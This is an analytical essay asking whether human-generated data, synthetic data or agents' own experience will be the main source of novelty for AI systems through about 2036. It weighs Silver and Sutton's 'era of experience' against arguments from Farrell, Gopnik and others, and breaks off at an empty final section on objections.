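# Will human-generated data remain the main source of novelty for AI systems over the next decade?

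## What the forecast claims and how it can be judged

The forecast is that people will remain the main source of what is new to artificial intelligence (AI) systems until about 2036. So far, these systems have learned mostly from human-generated data, meaning the text, images, recordings, demonstrations, labels and ratings that people produce, whether or not they intend them for training. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned language by predicting web pages, books and computer code piece by piece. Silver and Sutton (2025) make a well-known rival forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Both work on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. They expect data from systems' own actions to become the dominant means of improvement and eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data" used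 today.

Scale sells human-made training data, so its income depends on whether Silver and Sutton are right. In *Era of Experience*, its response to them, the company credits its contributors with a central role in the progress so far and sees both opportunities and challenges in a shift towards more autonomous systems. Neither Scale nor researchers who have spent their careers on reinforcement learning are neutral judges.

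The answer also bears on how fast AI can improve. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated the stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If models need new human material to get better, what people write will limit their progress. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human feedback may stop providing useful information once a model matches the people who grade it.

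Silver and Sutton suggest that a system that had learned to reason from the human thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it. Their example of a system that departed from human ideas is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

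### How data enters a model

Data reaches a language model in four ways. The first, pre-training, uses by far the most data. The model predicts each next token in a large corpus and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, followed by 100 billion tokens of more specialised "midtraining" and 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle.

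The next stage is fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the model is already fluent from earlier training, and the examples teach it to follow requests, call tools, keep up a conversation and reply in the language and script the user wants. People or other models can write these examples.

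In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and attempts that score higher become more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model trained to imitate them, or a verifier (an automatic check such as a proof checker or a test suite for code).

Developers group fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together as post-training. A model needs post-training to become a usable assistant, but this stage uses far less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pre-training.

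The remaining route is use after release, when a user pastes in a document or the model searches the web, and the new material shapes the answer without changing any weights. The Russian company Yandex relies on this for rapidly changing information. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests in which a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues see a broader shift from learning during training towards learning at the time of use. They also note that agents, meaning systems that act and adapt to the results, can generate data that developers then feed back into training. A fact can therefore reach a system through search long before any training run includes it, though a person may still have written the page it came from.

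### Synthetic data and experience data

The two alternatives to human-generated data are synthetic data and experience data. Synthetic data is training data that a model or a program writes or renders. Experience data records a system's own actions and their results in a game, a simulator, a computer or the physical world. In their survey, Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between filtering existing text, generating text from a model's own parameters, and collecting data by trial and error in an environment.

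SYNTH, an open training corpus, shows why these labels need care. According to *It's All Training* (2026), its makers at the company PleIAs and several universities started with about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 80 million tokens, and used language models to turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written-out reasoning. Models trained on SYNTH need no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning because the corpus already includes instructions and answer formats, so the usual sequence of training stages is a convention that developers can drop. SYNTH is synthetic by the definition above, but most of its facts came from Wikipedia's volunteers, and the models that rewrote the articles had learned from human text.

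### What counts as new

"New" can describe what a system learns or what it produces, and something can be new in one sense but not the other. A language model that reads last night's election result learns something new to it, even though millions of people already know the result. A model that writes an original limerick produces something new, but no system learns from the limerick unless someone keeps it and trains on it. The forecast is about what systems learn. Their outputs are relevant because systems can learn from them, and a system whose outputs were both new and worth learning from would depend less on people.

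In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden says a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For example, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had a creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first.

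In a later article, Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, sets out three ways in which new ideas arise:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the comparison of an atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity moves around inside an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules always allowed but nobody had noticed.
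- Transformational creativity changes the rules. If every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring; the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that constraint and opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) applies the scheme to AI, classifying move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploration and Einstein's relativity as transformation. Boden concedes that any change of rule, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so separating the two categories requires someone to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. The claim that AI has only explored, never transformed, is therefore a weak argument for the forecast unless whoever makes it also says which changes count as fundamental.

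Boden's more useful observation may be that a computer can combine stored ideas without end, but that programs in 2009 knew too little about the world to make most of the combinations interesting. Language models have since acquired a very large store of such knowledge from human text. In the evolutionary art programs Boden describes, the software altered its own rules and a person picked the most pleasing images for the next round. So people can supply the judgement even when the machine generates the variation.

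Measures of novelty have the same problem. *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025) compares whole distributions of images instead of looking for exact copies, and finds AI-made images statistically distinct from human ones with samples as small as seven. But this distance does not measure worth, since random static would also be very distant from human art. Novelty scores also depend on what the work is compared with. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), on AI agents and their users, scores each agent's novelty against its own past, its peers and human text. Two users had agents that ranked near the top against their own past but much lower against their peers.

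A more exact definition comes from a group at Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, picture a system that turns out a sequence of items, and an observer who tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The sequence is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T > t$, there is some later item $T' > T$ with

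$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet something harder to predict further on. The sequence is learnable if seeing more of it always helps, that is, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended, from that observer's point of view, if its output meets both conditions.

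A television illustrates why both novelty and learnability are needed. If it shows random static, the observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing is new except noise that no one could predict. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, each switch brings novelty, but the observer learns nothing that helps predict the next channel. AlphaGo meets both criteria for a human observer. As training went on, it kept finding winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, and people who studied those moves got better against it. A language model with a fixed training set does not stay novel to an observer able to model that set, although it could keep surprising a reader with an ordinary memory for a long time. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that periodic retraining on new data, or new material in the prompt, complicates this conclusion.

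They also allow for systems that stay open-ended only for a while. The novelty of AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, began to level off after about a month of training. A source of novelty that levels off that soon matters little to a forecast about a decade.

This definition applies to endless sequences, but judging the forecast requires a definition that applies to single facts and ideas. From here on, "genuine novelty" means something that is absent from earlier records, can't be predicted from them without extensive computation, and is useful to a learner once found. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so an observer with unlimited computing power would never find one surprising, but real learners have limited computing power, so a hard proof is new to them. The result of a drug trial, by contrast, is contingent information, a fact that could have been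 otherwise and that someone or something has to observe.

### Three readings of "main source"

People who agree on what is new could still disagree about where most of it comes from, because "main source" has at least three meanings.

By volume, the main source is the one that supplies the largest share of new training data. Checking this depends on what developers publish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across model releases, gives developers separate points for stating how much data went into a model and for describing the data's mix of languages and domains. If a developer discloses neither, outsiders cannot work out any source's share.

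Judged by origin, the main source is where new ideas and facts first appeared, however often they were later copied or rewritten. SYNTH and AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language, show how much this measure can differ from volume. SYNTH holds about a thousand machine-written tokens for each token of Wikipedia it started from. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with around 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is also a thousand to one. But SYNTH mostly restates what people had already written, while AlphaProof's additional proofs first appeared in the program's own search.

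The main source by marginal value is the one whose loss would hurt performance most. Researchers can measure this by training a model with and without a given source. SYNTH's developers tested the written-out reasoning in their corpus this way, holding the number of tokens and training steps fixed. Their results show that a source's value depends on the task. Removing the reasoning barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions (from 42.2% to 41.8%), but lowered it from 24.3% to 22.0% on open-ended tasks and by 10 points on one test of nuclear engineering knowledge.

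The data that adds the most marginal value can also differ from the data where the facts originated. The SYNTH team compared its 600-million-parameter model with one that differed only in that it was trained on English Wikipedia itself and then briefly fine-tuned to answer in the right format. The SYNTH model scored 16 or 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions. Rewriting added a great deal of value but few facts, at least for a model far smaller than commercial ones.

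From here on, "main source" means the source with the most marginal value, unless stated otherwise. Volume is too easy to inflate by copying, and origin can be traced back endlessly (AlphaGo found its own moves, but people invented Go). Marginal value is also closest to what buyers of data would pay for and to how fast models can improve. The origin reading is still needed for the question of how far AI systems can depart from human ideas.

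"Cutting" a stream has to mean stopping the supply of new data while everything already collected stays in use. Otherwise the forecast would be trivially true, since a language model without any human text would have no human language. Even with this definition, if two streams can replace each other, cutting either one causes a small loss but cutting both causes a large one, so the losses can't be read as percentage shares of a total.

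The entries in the table below are illustrative judgements about typical cases, and nobody has measured them. In self-play, which appears in the third row, copies of a system produce their own training data by competing or setting each other problems.

| New item | By volume | By marginal value | By origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slang word | Human posts at first; model-written text may overtake them once chatbots pick up the word | Human text: without new posts a model misses the word or misreads it | The people who coined it |
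| A drug trial result | A few human-written reports, then perhaps many machine paraphrases | The trial report: no amount of computation on older text replaces it | Patients' bodies, which people measured and reported on |
| A winning game strategy | Experience data from self-play | Experience data; where self-play works, new human games add little | The program, inside rules that people invented |
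| A theorem | Machine-made proof attempts, if a program did the searching | Unsettled: depends on whether good problems or successful proofs are scarcer | Whoever proved it first, a person or a program |

The drug trial is hard to classify. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates human-generated data, which consists of observable human actions, from device-generated data, and a trial yields both, since instruments take readings and people write them up. Today the published result counts as human-generated because people run the trial and produce the record. If an AI system chose an experiment, ran it in an automated laboratory and logged the outcome, similar numbers would count as experience data. For facts of this sort, the forecast depends largely on whether people or AI systems are running the experiments in 2036.

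### Borderline data

Developers now heavily use several kinds of data that fit more than one definition, so a careless choice of label could by itself determine whether the forecast is judged correct.

Training with expert-written grading rules combines human-generated data with experience data. For example, a doctor lists what a good answer to a medical question must contain, which is human-generated data, and a model then makes thousands of attempts that software scores against the list, which are experience data. The attempts are by far the larger source by volume, but the marginal value of the rules depends on how much worse training would go without new ones. Silver and Sutton would regard such a score as human "prejudgement", because the expert decides what is good without seeing how the advice affects a patient, and they expect this to limit what the system can discover.

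Recordings of teleoperated robots, which a person steers by remote control, count as human-generated data. A person chose the movements that the robot learns to imitate, even though cameras and motors produce the files. Once the robot acts on its own and learns from the outcome, the new recordings are experience data.

Text that a model has rewritten from a human page is by definition synthetic, but its content usually comes from people. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* classes reworked web pages as "semi-synthetic", a category that also includes generated or corrected solutions to existing problems. It separates these from natural data and from fully synthetic data, where a model invents both the task and its solution. Few developers are likely to report their data in this much detail, which is another reason to distrust a single percentage of "synthetic" tokens.

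Users' corrections are the hardest data to classify. When a programmer tells a coding assistant that its fix broke the login page, the message is written by a person but is also a consequence of the assistant's own action. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and human company is part of that experience. They count a user's report that a cake tasted good as a reward from the environment. Under such a broad definition, their forecast could come true even if people still supplied most of the useful signal. This report uses a narrower definition, in which anything a person writes, says or rates is human-generated data, even when it arrives in the middle of an agent's work, whereas the error log from the broken login page is experience data.

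Some of the data that developers buy or collect is labeled human but is actually synthetic. *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) points to paid annotators who use language models to finish their tasks faster, and to the growing number of model-written pages on the web. Counting data by its label will therefore overstate the human share.

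## The case that human data stays the main source

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known defence of the forecast. Its writers, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, think most people misunderstand what AI models are. They argue that language and image models are not agents in the making, and compare them with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have worked out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which condense scattered information into a price or a statistic. On this view, a language model compresses a huge body of human text and lets people query and rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. In an April 2025 post, Cosma Shalizi,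 one of the four, called language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

This view has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, models only recombine what people have put into them. Eunice Yiu, a psychologist at Berkeley, takes this position in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, where she argues that models can summarise conventional wisdom but "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on conventional wisdom" as a young human can. In the moderate version, machines can search and find things nobody knew, but people will keep supplying the facts, problems and standards that the search depends on.

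Farrell and colleagues are closer to the moderate version. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day discover truths for itself, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so. They also expect large models to help reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual has noticed.

Four arguments support the forecast, but only the one about imitation could establish the strong version. The other three, about facts, standards and social change, could hold even if machines discover a great deal, so they support the moderate version at most.

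### Facts about human life

The argument from facts runs as follows:

1. Much of what a useful system needs to know about people is contingent: who won the election, what the rent is, whether the pain went away.
2. A language model has no contact with these events except through what people record.
3. So new facts about human life will keep coming from people.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that systems that perceive and act can generate new information about the world, whereas language models extract patterns from information that people have already generated.

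These facts need an observer, but not necessarily a human one. Thermometers, payment systems and server logs record many things that nobody writes up. Yiu and colleagues mention robots that revise their models after contact with the world, though they describe these robots' abilities as very limited. The argument is strongest for facts that depend on what someone thinks or feels, because a person is still the source even when a machine records the answer. Examples include whether a treatment made a patient feel better, why a voter switched parties, and whether a remark was meant as a joke.

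Such facts may also do little for a model's general ability, which is a bigger problem for the forecast. A model that was not trained on last month's news will get those events wrong, but it will be no worse at algebra or programming. Search can also supply the news. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim than the forecast, that people will remain the main source of news about people.

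### Imitation and innovation

A more ambitious argument is that language models learn by imitation, since they are trained to predict what people wrote, and imitation passes knowledge on without adding to it. New knowledge therefore has to come from somewhere else, and so far that has mostly meant people. Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Yiu and colleagues allow that imitators can make modest generalisations, such as inferring that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf, but they think striking innovations require inferences that go well beyond the cases a learner has seen.

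They tested this in 2023 with problems in which the usual tool is missing. One problem is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. In the innovation task, participants chose an object to do the job. In the imitation task, they chose the object that went best with the compass. They tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults, then gave five language models the same text, asking each question six times to cover every order of the options.

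| | Imitation: which object goes with the usual tool | Innovation: which object solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

GPT-4 came close to the adults on imitation, but every model did worse than the children on innovation. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the familiar association probably led it to wrong answers.

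These models are now several generations old, and even in 2023 the evidence was weaker than the contrast between children and machines suggests. GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points, but the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of roughly 5 points on that difference, so it could be chance. The gap of almost 20 points between GPT-4 and the adults is much harder to attribute to chance. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) points out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, yet Yiu and colleagues do not argue that children struggle to innovate. The 2025 paper interprets the scores as a sign of significant progress.

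Choosing among three objects is also much easier than inventing a tool, which people are surprisingly bad at. *Imitation by combination*, a study of preschoolers, describes earlier experiments in which children under seven could copy an adult making a tool but could not invent it themselves. San children in southern Africa, who have few commercial toys and so more reason to invent their own, were also poor innovators, and independent invention is rare even among adults.

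If so, human novelty probably comes less from gifted individuals than from many people trying things in different circumstances, within a culture that keeps what works. A large population of AI systems might do something similar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks whether models could also "lock in" an innovation, by recognising and explaining how it improves on earlier solutions. Without that step, a good idea from one conversation is lost unless a person saves it.

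Yiu and colleagues also describe a test that is closer to scientific discovery. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting with the machine, while language models that were given the children's results in words did not. However, some of the models cited the team's own published blicket papers as the source of their answers, so the test was not new to them. To limit this problem, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) calls the objects "nexioms". It also lets six models, including GPT-5, explore for themselves.

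According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), work from 2025 found that language-model agents reliably identify rules in which either of two blocks is enough to produce an effect, but fail on rules that require both. Human adults have the same bias, though young children don't. Since adults still make scientific discoveries, this bias alone can't rule out discovery.

More recent work on tool use suggests that models have trouble checking their ideas against the physical world. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, 100 problems that call for repurposing everyday objects. Prompting a model to list each object's parts and properties can organise its reasoning, but the model may still propose a plausible use without checking that the object has the properties needed. This weakness fits the moderate version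 better than the strong one, since it is more about testing ideas than having them. There is little evidence on the newest models. *CreativityBench* (2026), another test of this ability, describes creative tool use as largely underexplored in existing evaluations.

Both steps of the argument from imitation also have exceptions. Imitation can bring out knowledge that no single writer stated. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cites researchers who extracted latent knowledge about materials science from a word-embedding model, a simple program that represents words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning with a verifier makes successful attempts more likely, whether or not a person has ever made them. The theorems that AI systems have proved with such training are hard to reconcile with the strong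 version of the argument, that models only recombine. That claim is a poor basis for a forecast about 2036, though it was a reasonable hypothesis about the systems of 2023.

### Problems and standards of success

Even a system that makes its own discoveries needs a problem to work on and a way to tell success from failure. An automatic reward applies a test that someone has chosen. A proof checker, for instance, can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving. On this view, people will keep supplying problems and standards even when grading is automatic.

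Farrell and colleagues point to the tens of thousands of workers who rate model outputs and the skill users put into their prompts. Even models that write out their reasoning often start from a conversation with a person.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that optimisation needs a number, which may be a poor stand-in for the goal. They cite Netflix researchers who tried to train systems to produce "good art" by maximising hours of engagement. When goals conflict, there may be no correct number. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. One can ask a language model to balance such goals, but Farrell and Shalizi see no general way to measure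 how well it did.

The best reply is that standards can be reused. People invented the rules of Go once, and AlphaZero played millions of games under them. A proof checker can grade any number of proofs. Existing standards would keep working even if people stopped writing new ones, so the fact that people wrote them doesn't show how much new human data would add. Models can also set problems for each other, as they do in self-play, and draft their own grading rules.

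The argument is stronger where grading standards don't carry over between tasks. A checklist for advice on back pain is no use for grading advice on a tenancy dispute, which is one reason developers pay experts to write new checklists.

Farrell and Shalizi's point about conflicting goals is less relevant to training than it first appears. They are writing about bureaucracies, where part of the difficulty is who has the authority to decide. A minister can settle a trade-off in one sentence, which provides very little training data even though the decision may affect millions of people.

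### Changing tastes, language and institutions

A model learns from what people recorded up to a certain date. After that, people coin words, pass laws and get bored with styles they used to like. The model becomes less accurate about them, so it will need new data from people for as long as they keep changing.

Farrell and Shalizi explain why this is a particular problem for statistical models. Training for good average performance sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones. Models therefore tend to do badly with anything novel, and their output may not show it. The largest language models are also so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals.

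People also change their behaviour in response to the systems that measure them. Senior Chinese officials have used figures such as GDP to decide which provincial administrators to reward, and the administrators learned to manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation if leaders start to rely on reports written by language models, and they note that people are already trying to manipulate training data. Data collected before a model came into use may therefore misdescribe the people who now have to deal with it.

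Still, much of what a model learns does not go out of date. Arithmetic, most grammar and most chemistry will be the same in 2036, and models can use search to look up many of the changes in law and prices. The cost of retraining could also fall. Farrell and Shalizi themselves note that companies can update the models behind advertising and social media much faster, because those models are far cheaper to build.

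Taste is harder for the other side to explain. What people will find funny in 2036 depends partly on the jokes that people and machines tell before then. A model can guess, but only an audience's reactions can show whether it guessed right. Even if machines wrote most of the jokes, those reactions would still be human-generated data. This supports the moderate version of the case, in which people matter more as an audience and less as authors.

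### Whether people will keep supplying data

All four arguments address how much AI systems need from people, but none shows that people will keep providing it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and the economist Glen Weyl have long argued that people who contribute data should be paid, a proposal known as data dignity. They set it out in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Harvard Business Review, 2018). In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (Wired, 2020), they described AI as "a perilous belief that fails to recognize the agency of humans".

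Lanier applied the idea to large models in a 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.*, writing that "Big-model A.I. is made of people". He proposed software that would identify the people whose contributions mattered most to a valuable output. If a parent asked for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats, the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers who most influenced the film, or their estates, would get credit and perhaps money. People who had only helped the model learn grammar might get nothing at first.

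Lanier thinks AI companies have selfish reasons to pay people for their data, because models are only as good as their inputs. When he wrote, language models could produce essays much more easily than interactive virtual worlds, because so few virtual worlds existed to learn from. He suggested rewarding people who made more of them. Lanier has a stake in the matter, since he helped develop data dignity and works for a company that sells AI products, though paying contributors would presumably raise that company's costs.

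His example of virtual worlds is not strong, because programs can also generate virtual worlds and test whether they run. Assigning credit is difficult too. Farrell and Shalizi say that someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace outputs to individual sources, but tracing does not settle how to divide the credit between interchangeable sources. Even if past contributors are owed something, that does not show that models will need new contributions.

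The proposal's implications about incentives matter more to the forecast. Farrell and colleagues observe that writers and distributors need each other, that distributors nonetheless profit from getting writers' work cheaply, and that cheap digital copying has already contributed to a crisis in local newspapers. If chatbots answer questions from a newspaper's reports without sending it readers or money, the newspaper may stop covering the town council, and models may then have no record of the council's decisions to learn from. New human data could become more valuable to AI developers even as people produce less of it.

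## The case that experience takes over

Silver and Sutton doubt that human data would keep improving the strongest AI systems, even if people supplied as much of it as ever. Their April 2025 essay, written as a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, focuses more on the quality of human data than on its quantity. They accept that imitating people has made language models competent at a wide range of tasks, but they think imitation alone has not produced superhuman ability in many important fields and probably can't.

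### Why human data might run short

A strong system learns little from work that is worse than its own. A model that already solves most university mathematics exercises, for example, gains almost nothing from seeing more of them. The share of human writing that can still help a model therefore shrinks as it improves. Silver and Sutton believe that developers have used up most of the sources that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and that in mathematics, coding and science, systems are close to the limit of what they can learn from human data. They add that existing human data can't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, because nobody has come up with them yet.

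"Welcome to the Era of Experience" concludes that AI systems need data that gets harder as they improve. A system would soon outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data. An agent's own interactions might provide such data, because a stronger agent attempts harder things and so gets results that a weaker one would never have seen.

The step from existing data to future data is weak. Next year's papers will contain theorems that this year's don't, and people may well write most of those papers. So the argument also depends on the claim that systems learning from experience will make discoveries faster than people can supply them. Silver and Sutton say that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures. A system can also derive results that aren't stated in its training data. According to El Español's *La Superinteligencia se acerca y este experto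 en IA avisa* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed in November to have used the company's language model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, though the proof still needs independent verification.

### How the agents would differ from chatbots

Silver and Sutton expect agents in the new era to learn over much longer periods. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. They give the example of a health agent that reads data from a user's wearable devices for months, tracks sleep, activity and diet, and adjusts its advice as trends emerge. Such an agent could recommend something that does no good at first but helps later. It would also learn whether its advice worked, which a chatbot can rarely learn from a short conversation.

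The agents would act in the world as well as exchange text with a user. Language models first learned to use software tools mainly from human examples, but coding systems now rely more on the results of running their own code. Silver and Sutton expect the same shift elsewhere, with agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

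Agents that learn from experience would be rewarded according to the consequences of their actions. A language tutor could learn from its student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength. Silver and Sutton call the limit set by expert ratings an "impenetrable ceiling", which is probably too strong. People can often recognise good work they could not have produced, as readers do with novels, so the limit is somewhere above the rater's own ability.

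Finally, the agents could reason in non-human terms. Current models reason in something close to ordinary language, which Silver and Sutton think is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium. They also want agents to build a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the effects of an action. Before recommending a gym, the health agent could use one to estimate how joining would affect a user's heart rate.

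Much of this approach is old. In what Silver and Sutton call the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered backgammon, Go and the video game StarCraft II, but those were closed problems with exact rewards. Language models then offered far more breadth, and most of the field moved to them. Silver and Sutton think the field gave up something valuable when it moved, a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They think agents can now combine that ability with breadth, because agents have started to operate computers and reinforcement learning has started to work on open-ended reasoning.

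### What people would still do

People would choose the goals. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user asks for help with getting fitter, and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then serves to adjust that reward. The essay gives no equations, but the scheme amounts to two nested problems. Let $g$ be the user's goal, $o_t$ what the agent observes at time $t$, and $r_\phi$ a reward function with adjustable weights $\phi$. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward:

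$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(o_t, g)\Big].$$

The outer problem is to choose the weights that leave the user most satisfied with the resulting behaviour, where $U$ stands for the user's feedback:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi_\phi)\big].$$

The inner problem can use millions of sensor readings, while the outer one might need only an occasional rating. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

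Most data could therefore come from experience while the most valuable additional data still came from people. Their ratings would be a tiny fraction of the total, but without them an agent might spend months pursuing the wrong goal. As with expert-written grading rules, the value of new ratings depends on how well the old ones carry over to other tasks.

### What researchers and investors have staked on it

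Silver left Google DeepMind, where he had led work on reinforcement learning, and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major funding) to date. The state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million and lists Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google among the other investors. The UK government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, but the government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* does not give the amount.

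In June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply Ineffable with computing, including one of its largest clusters of a new type of Nvidia chip. Google and Nvidia therefore stand to earn money from Ineffable's spending as well as from any success it has. Venture investors can also back an idea they think will probably fail if the possible payoff is large enough, so the size of the round is weak evidence about the odds of success.

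Ineffable's plan is stricter than the essay's about avoiding human data. In the same announcement, the company describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs "without relying on human data". It expects this system to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that there will be no pre-training. The essay instead proposes building on today's systems, and its agents learn from what users tell them. If Ineffable failed, Silver and Sutton's forecast could still come true through agents that start from human text and then improve mostly through their own experience.

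There is little public evidence of progress. In September, Kahn reported that six senior staff had joined, including four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, but reported no research results, and the company declined to say more. Some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree with Silver and believe language models can still improve a great deal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

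Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They want to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. A known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with a training method he and his colleagues have worked on.

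Sutton and Javed base their plan on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation needs constant updating. This supports learning from experience but raises doubts about learning in simulators, which Silver still favours. According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver included simulated experience in his vision of the next advance when he spoke to Wired in April 2026. The hypothesis also supports the case for human-generated data. If the world is too big for any single agent, it helps to have many observers in many places, and several billion people already observe the world and write down some of what they see.

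### The record of past breakthroughs

Sutton was confident in this approach long before the essay. In 2019 he published *The Bitter Lesson*, which The Decoder summarises as the claim that AI's biggest leaps came from systems with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge, rather than from human insight. Language models fit this lesson only in part, because they use a simple, general method and a lot of computing power but get their knowledge from people.

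In his 2025 essay *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets*, AI researcher Jack Morris attributes four breakthroughs to data sources that developers had just learned to use. Image recognition advanced with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Language models drew on internet text, chatbots on human ratings, and reasoning models on verifiers. If the pattern holds, the next breakthrough will come from another untapped source, and Morris suggests video or robots.

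This history supports Silver and Sutton less than it first appears to. People made the first three sources, and only the verifiers produce feedback automatically. Morris's two candidates for the next source give their case mixed support, since people film most videos, while a robot acting on its own would produce experience data. The history covers only four cases, chosen in hindsight. Each breakthrough also needed better methods and faster chips, so it is hard to tell how much the data contributed.

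### Objections and replies

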